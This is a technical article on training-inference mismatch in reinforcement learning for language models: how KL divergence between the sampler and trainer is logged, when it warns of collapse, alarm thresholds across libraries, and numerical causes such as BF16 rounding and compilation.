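In the bypass run, where the ratio was π_θ/μ, both KL estimates, k1 and k3, rose noticeably. The loss had no comparable spikes, so the problem was visible in the KL but not in the loss. The paper does not report how many steps passed between the rise in KL and the fall in reward.

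Bypass changes the training objective as well as the plotted metric, so comparing the two runs is not a clean test of the two metrics. Logging both ratios in a single run would be. An engineer who recomputes π_old can do this with almost no overhead, since the trainer already holds μ and π_old for every sampled token.

The right pair might not have given a useful warning. One of the paper's GRPO runs had a small mean gap between the engines in every batch, despite large outliers. If that was the failing run, an engineer watching only the mean would have seen nothing alarming.

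The researchers did find a signal of bias while the KL was flat. For each unclipped token they computed

C = −(r − 1) × A

where r is the PPO ratio and A is the advantage. This is the token's contribution to the loss, shifted so that it is zero when r = 1. They averaged it separately over tokens with positive and negative advantages. With vLLM, the two averages separated when the trainer used its own recomputed probabilities, which is the asymmetry between negative and positive advantages noted earlier. With VeXact, values computed from the trainer's and the sampler's probabilities agreed.

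KL can miss this because it ignores the sign of the advantage. If half the tokens have an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 1.01, and the other half have an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 0.99, the update has made every bad token more likely and every good one less likely. The mean k1 and k3 are both only 0.00005, and they would be the same if every token had moved in the right direction. C is +0.01 on every token in this example, but would be −0.01 if they had all moved in the right direction.

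Training was also more stable under VeXact than under vLLM with other seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model. These repeats strengthen the evidence that the mismatch does harm, but they are weaker evidence about whether a KL curve would have revealed it in time.

### Lower KL without stability

Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, logged KL(μ‖π_old), which isolates engine mismatch, and estimated it with k1. Their on-policy runs used 4,096 math problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens.

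The run with a capped engine ratio in the loss was stable, and the run without it collapsed quickly. The team then repeated both runs with routing replay, in which the training engine reuses the experts that the inference engine selected. Replay reduced the KL divergence, but the run without the ratio still collapsed quickly, and the run with the ratio performed no better than before.

A run whose loss corrects for the mismatch between the sampling and update policies can succeed at a higher KL than a run that fails, so choosing between the two recipes by KL alone would mean picking the wrong one. The risk at a given KL depends on how the loss handles the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, and a threshold taken from a corrected run may be far too lenient for an uncorrected one.

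Zheng and colleagues suspect that replay adds its own bias, because the trainer then optimizes a model with experts that it might not have chosen. KL does not measure that bias. Alternatively, the mismatch may have been smaller but still too large for an uncorrected loss. The experiment shows that not every reduction in KL is enough, but a much lower KL might still have prevented the collapse.

Their result conflicts with earlier experiments in which routing replay stabilized training. They point out that those runs lasted at most 180 steps and sampled in 16-bit precision, while theirs sampled in 8-bit. A run that ends at step 180 with a low KL cannot show whether training would have collapsed at step 300.

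The terms are also somewhat circular. Zheng and colleagues define stable training as steady improvement and a smoothly changing internal state, which they monitor partly through this KL. If a jump in KL counts as instability, KL will appear to track instability. Researchers have to define collapse by reward and benchmark scores alone to test whether KL predicts it.

### Collapses that involve another quantity

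Sampler-trainer KL is unlikely to rise in some collapses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, uses "collapse" for a state in which most groups of responses earn identical rewards. The model can't learn from such groups, so its weights may barely change. If they barely change, staleness stays low and the engine mismatch is unlikely to change. The guide recommends watching the share of groups with no variation in reward.

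The KL between the trained policy π_θ and the reference policy π_ref can also rise during a collapse, and it may be confused with the KL between the sampling and update policies. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason with "soft" tokens, which are weighted mixtures of ordinary token representations. They normally sampled with a top-p of 0.95 and a mixing temperature of 0.1. Raising top-p to 1.0 or the temperature to 0.25 made training collapse, and the KL between π_θ and π_ref increased substantially.

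That is reference KL, which does not compare the sampler with the trainer. Zheng, Gu and colleagues attribute the collapse to soft tokens that fell outside the range of inputs the model had learned to handle. The case is therefore not evidence for or against sampler-trainer KL as a warning.

### High readings in runs that kept learning

A user of NVIDIA's NeMo RL library trained the small vision model Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct to click on circles. The run logged the KL from the sampler to the trainer, which compares the two engines on the same weights and tokens. The user expected values below 0.01, but the KL mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.65. It was typically around 0.45 in the first 20 steps, 0.30 in the next 20 and 0.20 in the last 22, with a spike to 1.75 at step 22. Reward still rose to about 1.0, and validation accuracy reached 95%.

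The library's developers consider such values far too high. In December 2025, the code change *chore: fix grpo functional test metric* (RayenTian, 2025) lowered the highest KL that a GRPO test accepts from 1.05 to 0.001. According to the accompanying note, the metric should normally be below the new limit. The user's early readings were about 450 times that limit.

A fixed threshold would have raised a false alarm from the first step of this run, though the trend gave little cause for alarm because the KL fell as the model learned. A large gap that is present from the start could also come from a recording or preprocessing error rather than growing damage. The run lasted only 62 steps, so a later collapse can't be ruled out. The vLLM run on Qwen3-30B-A3B described earlier was still improving at step 62 and began to fail after step 280.

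Longer runs have also avoided collapse despite mismatch. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues on a mixture-of-experts model, the uncorrected run kept a reward of about 0.74 with steady entropy. The gradients were more alarming in the run with the exact, uncapped ratio, where the norm peaked at 70. Marek and Ryabinin's uncorrected 800-step run also avoided collapse.

A run may lose accuracy without collapsing. Yu and colleagues found that every positive setting of their correction threshold gave better benchmark results than leaving the mismatch uncorrected. An alarm in the uncorrected run would have wrongly predicted collapse, but it would still have been a useful sign that the model could do better.

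Very high KL preceded failure in *Sparrow* (2026), a study of training with a sparse sampler, which leaves out part of the computation that the trainer performs. Aggressive sparsity made the KL orders of magnitude higher than in a run on Qwen3-4B-Base with 64-fold staleness. The sparse run crashed late in training, even though the researchers capped the importance ratios and rejected mismatched samples. The high KL correctly marked the run as risky, but the run survived for some time, so an engineer could not have predicted from the KL alone when it would fail.

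Other signals raise false alarms too. *What Broke & Why* describes a 32-billion-parameter model training on difficult competition math, in which 70% of steps showed zero reward, zero loss and clipping of every ratio. In those steps, every response in a group was wrong. The team decided to stop the run, then found that the model was learning steadily from the other 30%. KL would need to be judged against imperfect signals like these.

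### Lead times

The table lists what the researchers compared in each run and what happened. "Not given" means the source reports a change but not the number of steps between it and the failure.

| Run | Policies compared | Statistic | Warning and lead time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, failing BF16 algorithms | μ and π_old | Mismatch metric, defined slightly differently in each library | Grew beforehand; steps not given | Collapsed |
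| Qi and colleagues, stable algorithms | μ and π_old | Same | Stayed bounded | Stable |
| Dong and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B | μ and π_old | Standard deviation of the ratio | Often the earliest sign; steps not given | Performance declined |
| *LongCat-Next*, image questions | μ and the training policy | Responses with a probability gap above 0.4 | Rose with entropy and gradient norm; steps not given | Reward declined |
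| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, recomputation | π_old and π_θ | k1 and k3 | None in the first 700 steps | Reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 |
| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, bypass | μ and π_θ | k1 and k3 | Rose noticeably; steps not given | Reward fell to about 0.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, replay without the ratio | μ and π_old | k1 | Replay reduced the KL; no warning reported | Collapsed quickly |
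| Zheng and colleagues, ratio without replay | μ and π_old | k1 | KL larger than with replay | Stable |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | μ and π_old | Absolute gap in response log-probability | About zero steps | Collapsed near step 300 |
| *Sparrow*, sparse sampler | Sampler and trainer | KL | Very high; steps not given | Crashed late |
| Zheng, Gu and colleagues, altered sampling | π_θ and π_ref | Reference KL | Rose; steps not given | Collapsed |
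| NeMo RL user, circle clicking | μ and π_old | KL | High from the start, then fell | 95% accuracy after 62 steps |

Only the Qwen3-4B-Base run gives even a rough lead time for engine mismatch, and in that run the sharp rise in KL coincided with the fall in accuracy. In the stale-data run by Huang and colleagues described earlier, KL spiked before reward fell, but the effective sample size had already collapsed by then. These results don't show whether an engineer should typically expect 5 steps of warning or 500.

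The amount of warning needed depends on how fast the run fails. The final drop in the recomputation run took only about 55 steps, roughly the interval between the researchers' tests on AIME, so a metric logged at every step could have helped even if it gave only 20 steps of warning. The earlier decline, over 650 steps, left far more time to act but might have been harder to distinguish from noise.

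A warning may also come too late to save the run. Dong and colleagues often could not prevent collapse by returning to an earlier checkpoint, so an engineer also needs to know how far before the warning the last healthy checkpoint was saved.

A team could measure lead time using ordinary training runs. It could define collapse as, for example, reward staying 10% below its previous peak for 50 steps, and choose an alarm rule before looking at the test runs. It could then count the steps from alarm to collapse in each run that collapsed, and check the healthy runs for false alarms. Published curves rarely come with such definitions, and a reader who estimates the timing of the alarm and the collapse from a smoothed plot could easily be wrong by more than the lead time itself.

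### Prediction, coincidence and cause

The sanity test supports the claim that divergence predicts collapse, because the mismatch grew before the collapses. The Qwen3-4B-Base result supports only the claim that the two occur together. The rise in bad responses in *LongCat-Next* is also closer to showing that they occur together, since the report shows several curves moving together but doesn't establish which moved first.

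Experiments that changed the sampler show that disagreement between the sampling and training engines can cause collapse. In the experiments with VeXact, replacing vLLM with a bit-identical sampler prevented the collapse. Qi and colleagues kept training in BF16 and raised only the sampler's precision, and with 32-bit sampling the run showed no sign of collapse.

A model can collapse without the KL rising first, because drift like that in the "yes" and "no" example can ruin it while the KL is falling.

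The KL can also predict a collapse without causing it. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, biased token weights widened the gap between the two policies although the engines stayed the same. The widening gap was a symptom of harmful updates, even if it also did further harm, so lowering the KL would not remove the bias in the weights. Something similar may explain why routing replay reduced the KL in the Qwen team's runs but did not rescue the uncorrected run.

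The evidence supports investigating a run when the gap between μ and π_old keeps growing, particularly if the loss does not correct for that gap. There is much less support for stopping a run because of one high reading.

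## Setting alarms and reading the divergence beside other metrics

An alarm on the divergence should trigger a set of checks. These require a baseline to compare against and other metrics to help explain the reading.

### Measuring a baseline with fixed weights

Before training, an engineer can load the starting weights into both engines and process 10 to 20 batches without updating the weights, using the prompts, temperature, precision and length limit planned for the run. Staleness is then zero, so the gap between μ and π_old comes only from differences between the engines and from logging errors. The spread of the gap across batches shows how much it varies by chance. Running the trainer twice on the same batch shows how much noise the trainer adds.

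The clipped fraction also needs a baseline. In image-generation training, verl-omni's developers measured it at step 1, before any update. With recomputed probabilities, the KL was about 0.000001 and the trainer clipped about 1% of ratios. Under bypass, the KL was 0.000033 and the clipped fraction was 9%, even after they fixed a precision bug. They attribute the remaining gap to differences between the attention code in vLLM and PyTorch. Without this baseline, someone who saw 9% mid-run might lower the learning rate unnecessarily.

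A metric that compares μ with π_θ has a different normal level, which depends on how far ahead the sampler works. In Hugging Face's survey, the library OAT generates one batch ahead, NeMo RL can queue several, and PipelineRL's queue has no built-in limit. A team needs a second baseline for this kind of metric, measured early in training once the queue has filled.

### What to log at each step

| Metric | What it adds | Extra cost |
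|---|---|---|
| Mean k1 and k3, μ against π_old | Size of the engine gap | A forward pass, if the trainer doesn't already compute π_old |
| 99th and 99.9th percentiles of \|log r\| | Whether the gap is growing on many tokens | A sort or histogram |
| Share of tokens with \|log r\| above 1 | Whether large disagreements are becoming more common | Negligible |
| Maximum \|log r\|, with its token and context | An example to inspect | Negligible |
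| Perplexity gap, mean and worst response | Bad responses that a token average hides | Negligible |
| Effective sample size, from uncapped ratios | The combined effect of length and outliers | Negligible |
| Clipped fraction, high and low sides | How often the loss ignores a token | Negligible |
| Entropy | Whether the model is becoming more certain | Small if estimated from sampled tokens |
| Response length and share cut off at the limit | How far token errors can compound | Negligible |
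| Gradient norm before clipping | How strongly the batch pushes the weights | None, if the trainer clips the norm |
| Reward and a held-out benchmark | Whether the model is still improving | Extra generation for the benchmark |

The metrics themselves add little overhead. Li puts the overhead of verl's correction code at 1–3% of computation and about 1% of the model's memory. The forward pass for π_old takes more computation, roughly a third of a full training pass, but running it on one batch in ten adds only about 3% to the training engine's work.

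Effective sample size can look healthy even when the sampling and update policies have diverged. verl's *Rollout Correction Helper Module* (2025) computes it after capping the weights, and only when the user has turned weighting on. In the earlier example of 10,000-token responses with a KL of 0.0002 per token, the effective share of the batch was 2%. Capping response weights at 2, verl's default, raises that share to 33%. The higher figure is correct for the capped weights used in the update, but it hides how far the policies have diverged. The metric `rollout_is_ratio_fraction_high` uses the uncapped weights, and here it would show that 9% of responses exceed the cap.

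Capping also disables some alarms. Li's sample code raises a warning in any of these cases:

- the mean weight is below 0.5 or above 2
- the standard deviation of the weights is above 1
- the effective sample size is below 0.3
- the absolute KL is above 0.1
- the token-level chi-square is above 1

With a cap of 2, the mean weight can't exceed 2 and the standard deviation can't exceed 1, so neither of those upper limits can trigger a warning. In the example, the effective sample size of 0.33 is just within its limit, so only the low mean of 0.43 would trigger one.

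Percentiles can mislead in a similar way. According to *Rollout Importance Sampling*, nano-verl's guide to a variant of verl, the 99th percentile of the weights should be close to the cap if truncation is working. But if log-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02, the 99th percentile is only 1.05. A value near a cap of 2 would mean about one token in a hundred has a ratio of 2 or more, which is a reason to investigate.

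### Metric names in different libraries

The definitions below come from SWIFT's documentation, Li's guides to verl, NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL*, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* and Thinking Machines' *RL Hyperparameters*, a guide to its training service, Tinker.

| Library | Metric | Policies compared | Formula or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | `rollout_corr/kl`, `k3_kl` | μ and π_old, or μ and π_θ under bypass | Mean k1, mean k3 |
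| verl | `rollout_corr/chi2_seq` | Same | Mean squared product of token ratios, minus 1 |
| SWIFT | `rollout_correction/kl`, `k3_kl` | μ and π_θ | Mean k1, mean k3 |
| SWIFT | `rollout_correction/chi2_seq` | μ and π_θ | Mean squared geometric mean of token ratios, minus 1 |
| NeMo RL | `gen_kl_error` | μ and the training engine's policy | k3 |
| NeMo RL | `policy_kl_error` | Same | k3 with the two policies swapped |
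| NeMo RL | `token_mult_prob_error` | Same | Mean of exp(\|log r\|), so 1 is a perfect match |
| NeMo RL | `sampling_importance_ratio` | Same | Mean ratio |
| Tinker | `kl_sample_train_v1`, `kl_sample_train_v2` | μ and π_θ | Two KL estimators |
| TRL (GRPO) | `kl` | π_θ and π_ref | Reference KL |

The `kl` metric in TRL, Hugging Face's training library, is the easiest to misread. It measures KL from the reference model and appears only if the user turns on the reference penalty, which is off by default. With vLLM, TRL applies a capped importance ratio by default, and a code change on GitHub shows that it also logs the log-probability differences and ratios behind this correction. These differences and ratios are the metrics to plot for engine mismatch. According to Hugging Face, `objective/kl` in TRL's older PPO trainer is also reference KL, while `policy/approxkl_avg` measures the change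 between consecutive policies.

"Clipped" has three meanings in these logs. SWIFT's `clipped_frac` is the share of importance weights that the correction capped or masked. TRL's `clip_ratio/region_mean` is the share of tokens affected by PPO clipping, and its `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of responses that the length limit cut off.

An example from NVIDIA shows how much the direction of the formula matters. vLLM assigned the token "au" a log-probability of about −5, while the trainer assigned it about −15. The token's `gen_kl_error` is 9 and its `policy_kl_error` is about 22,015. In a batch of a million tokens where all the others match exactly, the average `gen_kl_error` would be 0.000009 and the average `policy_kl_error` 0.022. `policy_kl_error` is not strictly an estimate of the reverse KL, but it works well as an alarm for tokens to which the sampler assigns a much higher probability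 than the trainer does.

### Published magnitudes

Thinking Machines reports that, in its experience, training is stable when the KL between μ and π_θ stays below 0.01. NVIDIA considers engine mismatch below 0.001 acceptable, but also cites about 0.001 as the typical level, so an ordinary run could fall on either side of the limit. Neither company ties its figure to a particular model or precision.

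*train inference mismatch report*, a project report on training with compressed communication, describes the other extreme, a KL of about 4.1 between vLLM and the compressed trainer at step 20 while training was "proceeding normally". Masking every token whose ratio fell outside a fivefold band would have removed about 61% of tokens.

| Source | Model and engines | Reading | Advice or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
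| verl-omni | Image model, vLLM and PyTorch | 0.000033 | Normal at step 1 |
| Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0001, rising to about 0.00035 | Performance declined |
| NVIDIA | Not given | 0.001 | Investigate above this |
| Thinking Machines | Not given | 0.01 | Stable below this |
| vLLM, relaying Fireworks | GLM-5.2 | 0.013 | Clipping discarded 45% of tokens |
| Li | Sample code for verl | 0.1 | Warn above this |
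| NeMo RL user on GitHub | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, H100 processors | 0.15 to 0.65 | Learned for 62 steps |
| *train inference mismatch report* | vLLM and FSDP with compression | 4.1 | Still training at step 20 |

The figure for Dong and colleagues is the estimate made earlier from their ratio spreads. Their failing run had a much lower KL than the two runs at the bottom of the table, which were still learning when last measured. Few of these sources report precision, which makes the figures hard to reuse.

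A KL limit doesn't transfer between runs with different response lengths. Under the earlier assumption of independent, normally distributed log-ratios, a KL of 0.001 per token leaves an effective share of 37% at 500 tokens but only 0.005% at 5,000. The limit also depends on the loss, since a run that corrects for the ratio can tolerate a KL at which an uncorrected run fails. Limits also differ in what they cover, as Thinking Machines' includes staleness while NVIDIA's is meant for the gap between engines.

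NVIDIA's rules of thumb for KL and `token_mult_prob_error` don't match. It associates a steep rise in `token_mult_prob_error` past 1–2% with a fault in how the trainer updates weights, and very spiky values with bugs in the inference engine or in copying weights to it. If log-ratios are normally distributed, a KL of 0.001 gives an error of about 3.7%, so an engineer who sets alarms on both metrics should expect the `token_mult_prob_error` alarm to go off first.

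### Fixed limits and limits relative to the baseline

A fixed limit is best at catching problems that exist from the start. In the NeMo RL user's run, a limit relative to the starting value would have missed the problem, apart from one spike.

Relative limits catch growth better than fixed ones. The KL that Dong and colleagues reported rose about 3.5-fold without reaching 0.001. In a failed image-generation run that verl-omni describes, the KL grew to only 0.0008, while a healthy run's stayed near zero. It therefore makes sense to use a fixed limit for the baseline and a relative limit for the rest of the run.

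The relative limit has to allow for noise. If readings were normally distributed, an alarm at three standard deviations above the baseline would go off by chance about four times in 3,000 steps, and heavy tails would make false alarms more frequent. Using the median of the last 10 steps avoids most false alarms from isolated spikes but delays the warning by about 5 steps. Investigating when that median exceeds twice the baseline is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has validated this rule across runs.

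Waiting too long to act is also a risk. Li recommends logging without correction and monitoring for one or two epochs (passes over the dataset) before adjusting any settings. But Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed about halfway through its second epoch, so waiting two epochs would have been too long.

### Patterns across metrics

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
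| KL high from step zero | Logging error, or different settings in the two engines | With fixed weights, compare the engines token by token on one short response; check temperature, mask and alignment |
| KL rising with gradient norm | Growing engine mismatch, or staler data | Split the log-ratio into engine mismatch and staleness; check response length and queue depth |
| Maximum rising, mean flat | Longer responses, or a few extreme tokens | Check the share of tokens beyond a fixed limit; read the worst tokens |
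| Reward falling, KL flat | KL compares the wrong policies, faulty scoring, or harmful updates unrelated to mismatch | Confirm that the metric includes μ; rescore saved responses; run a held-out benchmark |
| Entropy falling, KL flat | Normal learning, or lost variety that may hide a growing mismatch | Compare log-odds gaps among tokens of similar probability; check the reward spread within groups |

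A high KL at step zero can come from a small difference in settings. The verl-omni developers traced one case to position encodings, which mark each token's place in the text. The inference code calculated them from the number of real tokens, while the training code used the padded length. The developers recommend finding this fault by comparing the first-step KL of two runs that differ only in the suspect setting.

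When only the maximum rises, the best evidence is the tokens with the highest KL. Twinkle, another training library, can track the top 10 at each step. If they are all special markers or come right after tool output, the cause may be in the text processing. For spiking ratios in a mixture-of-experts model, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), cited earlier by its subtitle, recommends first checking the maximum ratio, the entropy of the router's choices and how evenly the router spreads tokens among experts.

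The failed image-generation run shows why the KL should be read beside the rewards. The software added random noise at different stages of generation for different responses to the same prompt, so equally good responses could earn different scores. The reward spread grew from 0.07 to 0.10, the mean score fell from 0.78 to 0.62, and the run failed after 28 steps. When the software used the same noise stages for all responses generated on the same processor, training was still healthy after 181 steps. The rising KL was a real warning, but closing the gap between the engines would not have fixed the rewards.

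Falling entropy can hide a growing mismatch because the probability ratio between the engines depends on the model's confidence. In the identity from Yu and colleagues, a token with probability 0.90 and a log-odds difference of 0.1 between the engines has a ratio of 1.0105. If its probability rises to 0.97 while the difference triples to 0.3, the ratio is still 1.0105, so the KL stays flat.

### An invented run

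In the invented run below, a team trains a dense 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, recomputes π_old, and makes one update from each batch of 1,024 responses. Before starting, the team agrees to investigate if the median k3 exceeds twice its baseline or if responses double in length. It will intervene if k3 and the gradient norm both exceed twice their baselines, and return to an earlier checkpoint if the benchmark score falls by more than a fifth from its peak. The effective share is calculated from the KL and the response length, under the same assumptions as before.

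| | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 350 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean k3, μ and π_old | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 |
| 99.9th percentile of \|log r\| | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Tokens with \|log r\| above 1, per million | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 16 | 90 |
| Maximum \|log r\| | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Mean response length | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,500 |
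| Effective share | 67% | 64% | 45% | 11% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Gradient norm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.60 |
| Reward | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Benchmark score | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Decision | Continue | Continue | Investigate | Intervene | Continue | Return |

At step 200, the length has doubled and the maximum has risen, but the percentile, the share of extreme tokens, and the gap at each token position haven't changed. The engines differ no more than they did at the start. The maximum rose because the larger batch has more chances to include an extreme token. The team resumes training and marks this checkpoint to keep.

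At step 300, reward is still rising, but k3 is 2.5 times its baseline and the gradient norm has more than doubled. The log-odds gaps have also grown among tokens of similar probability, so the model has become more sensitive to the engines' arithmetic. The team halves the learning rate instead of waiting.

By step 350, k3 and the gradient norm have fallen slightly and the benchmark score is steady, so the team continues but tests more often. The effective share is still only 17%, so the run is far from its original condition. At step 400, the benchmark score has dropped by 38% and the team stops the run.

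### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

The checkpoint with the highest reward is a poor choice here because k3 was already well above its baseline at step 300. The team therefore repeats the fixed-weight measurement on saved checkpoints, finds a k3 of 0.0003 at step 250 and 0.0002 at step 200, and goes back to step 200. This discards 200 steps of training, whereas returning to step 350 would have discarded 50.

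When the team restores the weights, it also has to restore the optimizer state from the same checkpoint. The optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and otherwise gradients from the failed period will keep influencing the weight updates. The team also has to discard any queued responses generated by the abandoned weights and confirm that the inference engine has loaded the restored weights. The first k3 reading after the restart should match the fixed-weight measurement.

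The team also needs to change something, since Dong and colleagues often saw collapse return after restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Halving the learning rate at step 300 did not save the run, so the team might use the lower rate from step 200 and reduce the difference between the engines. If k3 starts rising again at about the same step, the damage may predate the checkpoint or the changes may be too small.

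All this is possible only if the old checkpoints still exist. With a standard Adam optimizer, a full checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 100 gigabytes, so many teams keep only the last few. Also keeping a checkpoint from every 100th step would have preserved step 200 and used about 400 gigabytes over this run.

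## Finding and removing numerical differences between the two engines

If the KL between μ and π_old is high before the first weight update, the cause is in the software, because both engines have the same weights. An engineer can look for the cause by keeping the weights and prompts fixed, changing one setting at a time and measuring the KL after each change.

| Test | Change to make |
|---|---|
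| 1. Returned probabilities | Make the inference engine return the probabilities it sampled from, then check one short response token by token |
| 2. Precision | Run both engines in FP16, or only the sampler in 32-bit |
| 3. Kernels and batch size | Turn off compilation in the sampler, then score one response alone and in a full batch |
| 4. Quantized sampling | Replace 8-bit sampling with 16-bit sampling |
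| 5. Expert routing | Make the trainer use the experts that the sampler chose |

The first test catches the logging errors described earlier, such as a missing temperature. If the KL is still high after this test, the engines' arithmetic probably differs.

After changing the trainer, the engineer can rescore the same responses, but a change to the sampler calls for new responses because rescoring old ones would understate the gap. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that the total log-probability gap on long responses was typically three times as large when they recorded it during sampling as when they compared two passes over finished text. A sampler is more likely to pick tokens whose probability it overestimates, so more of the errors during sampling have the same sign and add up.

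An operation can contribute to the mismatch even if fixing it leaves the KL unchanged. Zhu and colleagues built a system with no mismatch on Qwen3-30B-A3B, then put back one ordinary operation at a time. Each of three operations brought back 93–98% of the usual difference on its own. Their effects overlap instead of adding up, so removing one of five sources may barely lower the KL. It therefore makes sense to leave each fix in place while testing the next.

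### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant bits. BF16 keeps eight, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Engines usually add in 32-bit arithmetic, which has far smaller rounding errors than 16-bit arithmetic, and then round the total to 16 bits. Two 32-bit totals that differ only in the last bit can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and become different 16-bit numbers.

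Zhu and colleagues measured how far such a difference spreads by running the same text twice through their matched system, changing one input value for one token by one rounding step in one of the runs. On later tokens, the log-probabilities from the two runs differed 69–91% as much as those from two ordinary engines do. This is probably because the first difference changes which way later values round, and each of those changes adds a new error of a full rounding step. If so, the size of the rounding step matters more than the number of places where the engines differ. Dense models may be less sensitive than this one, because they have no choice of experts for a small error to change.

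### BF16 and FP16

Both formats use 16 bits, but they divide them differently between range and precision.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign bits | 1 | 1 |
| Exponent bits (range) | 8 | 5 |
| Fraction bits (precision) | 7 | 10 |
| Next number above 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 66,000 |
| Smallest number at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

FP16's steps are eight times finer. In the example above, it gives 258 in either order.

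FP16's narrow range causes very small gradients, such as 10⁻⁸, to round to zero. Trainers avoid this with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 65,536, before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. If a gradient overflows, the trainer lowers the multiplier. All the processors have to use the same multiplier, which complicates large systems, but PyTorch, Megatron and DeepSpeed already include loss scaling.

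*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* first compares BF16 and FP16 without training. Qi and colleagues generated 32 responses to each question in two sets of competition math problems with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, then rescored them in the training engine. The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. This is roughly the reduction expected from FP16's finer precision. Its rounding steps are eight times smaller, which should shrink log-ratios about eightfold and the KL, which depends on their square, about 64-fold.

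FP16 did not make the model noticeably better at math. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 30.9% on AIME 2024 in FP16, 29.9% in BF16 and 28.4% in 32-bit precision. Any benefit of FP16 in training should therefore come from closer agreement between the engines.

The group then trained on its 1,460 solvable problems with different combinations of precision, using vLLM and FSDP.

| Training | Sampling | Result |
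|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | Collapsed |
| BF16 | FP16 | Stayed stable for longer |
| BF16 | FP32 | No sign of collapse, but sampling was nearly three times slower |
| FP16 | FP16 | Stable, with nearly 100% training accuracy, the smallest mismatch and no loss of speed |

The FP32 result is informative because the trainer was still rounding to BF16. If the two engines' rounding errors are independent and similar in size, removing the sampler's error only halves the KL. That was enough here. Few teams could use 32-bit sampling for a full run, because generation already takes most of the compute and this would triple it, but testing it on a few batches takes little compute.

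FP16 also did better in other settings. BF16 training became unstable after about 150 steps on OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama. It collapsed after about 600 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Both runs stayed stable with FP16. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, FP16 was more stable and earned higher rewards with all three algorithms tested.

Removing the mismatch has another advantage over correcting for it in the loss. A corrected loss still optimizes the trainer's version of the model, while users get the inference engine's version. The best BF16 correction that Qi and colleagues tested reached 95% training accuracy and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% for FP16. However, the model also learned slowly with that correction, so the difference between the two versions may not explain the whole gap in scores.

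Zhang and colleagues had less success with FP16. Their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed much as it had in BF16, and the same learning-rate schedule stabilized both. The two groups used different numbers of updates per batch and different amounts of data, but neither difference obviously explains why their results disagree. FP16 probably shrinks the rounding errors without removing whatever in the updates amplifies them. It is still worth trying early because switching takes almost no effort, but a smaller KL at the start does not guarantee a stable run.

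### Where each engine rounds

Two engines can both use BF16 and still round at different points in a calculation. Suppose a model multiplies an intermediate value of 1.003 by 3. One engine stores the intermediate value in BF16, which rounds it to 1, so the product is 3. The other keeps the value in 32-bit precision and gets 3.009, which rounds to 3.0156 in BF16.

Compilation often causes this difference. A compiler merges several operations into one GPU program, which can hold intermediate values in 32-bit precision. In eager mode, the engine runs each operation separately and stores the intermediate values in BF16. By default, vLLM compiles the model, while the Hugging Face Transformers library runs it in eager mode.

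In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with all four combinations of compilation on or off in the two engines. Training was stable when both engines compiled the model or neither did, and collapsed when only one did, which is the default setup. This is easy to test because one setting, `enforce_eager`, switches vLLM to eager mode, although generation may be slower.

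The group then looked for a fix that keeps the compiled sampler. They found that compilation changes where values are rounded in three parts of the model: the position encoding (RoPE), the activation function (SwiGLU) and the normalization (RMSNorm). In each part, they made the trainer keep intermediate values in 32-bit precision and round only the output. The table gives the KL from vLLM to the trainer, in units of 0.0001, on the same responses.

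| Parts changed | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| RoPE | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| RMSNorm | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| All three | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |

Changing SwiGLU alone raised the KL in two of the models, even though the trainer's arithmetic became more precise. Extra precision in one engine lowers the KL only if it brings that engine's results closer to the other's.

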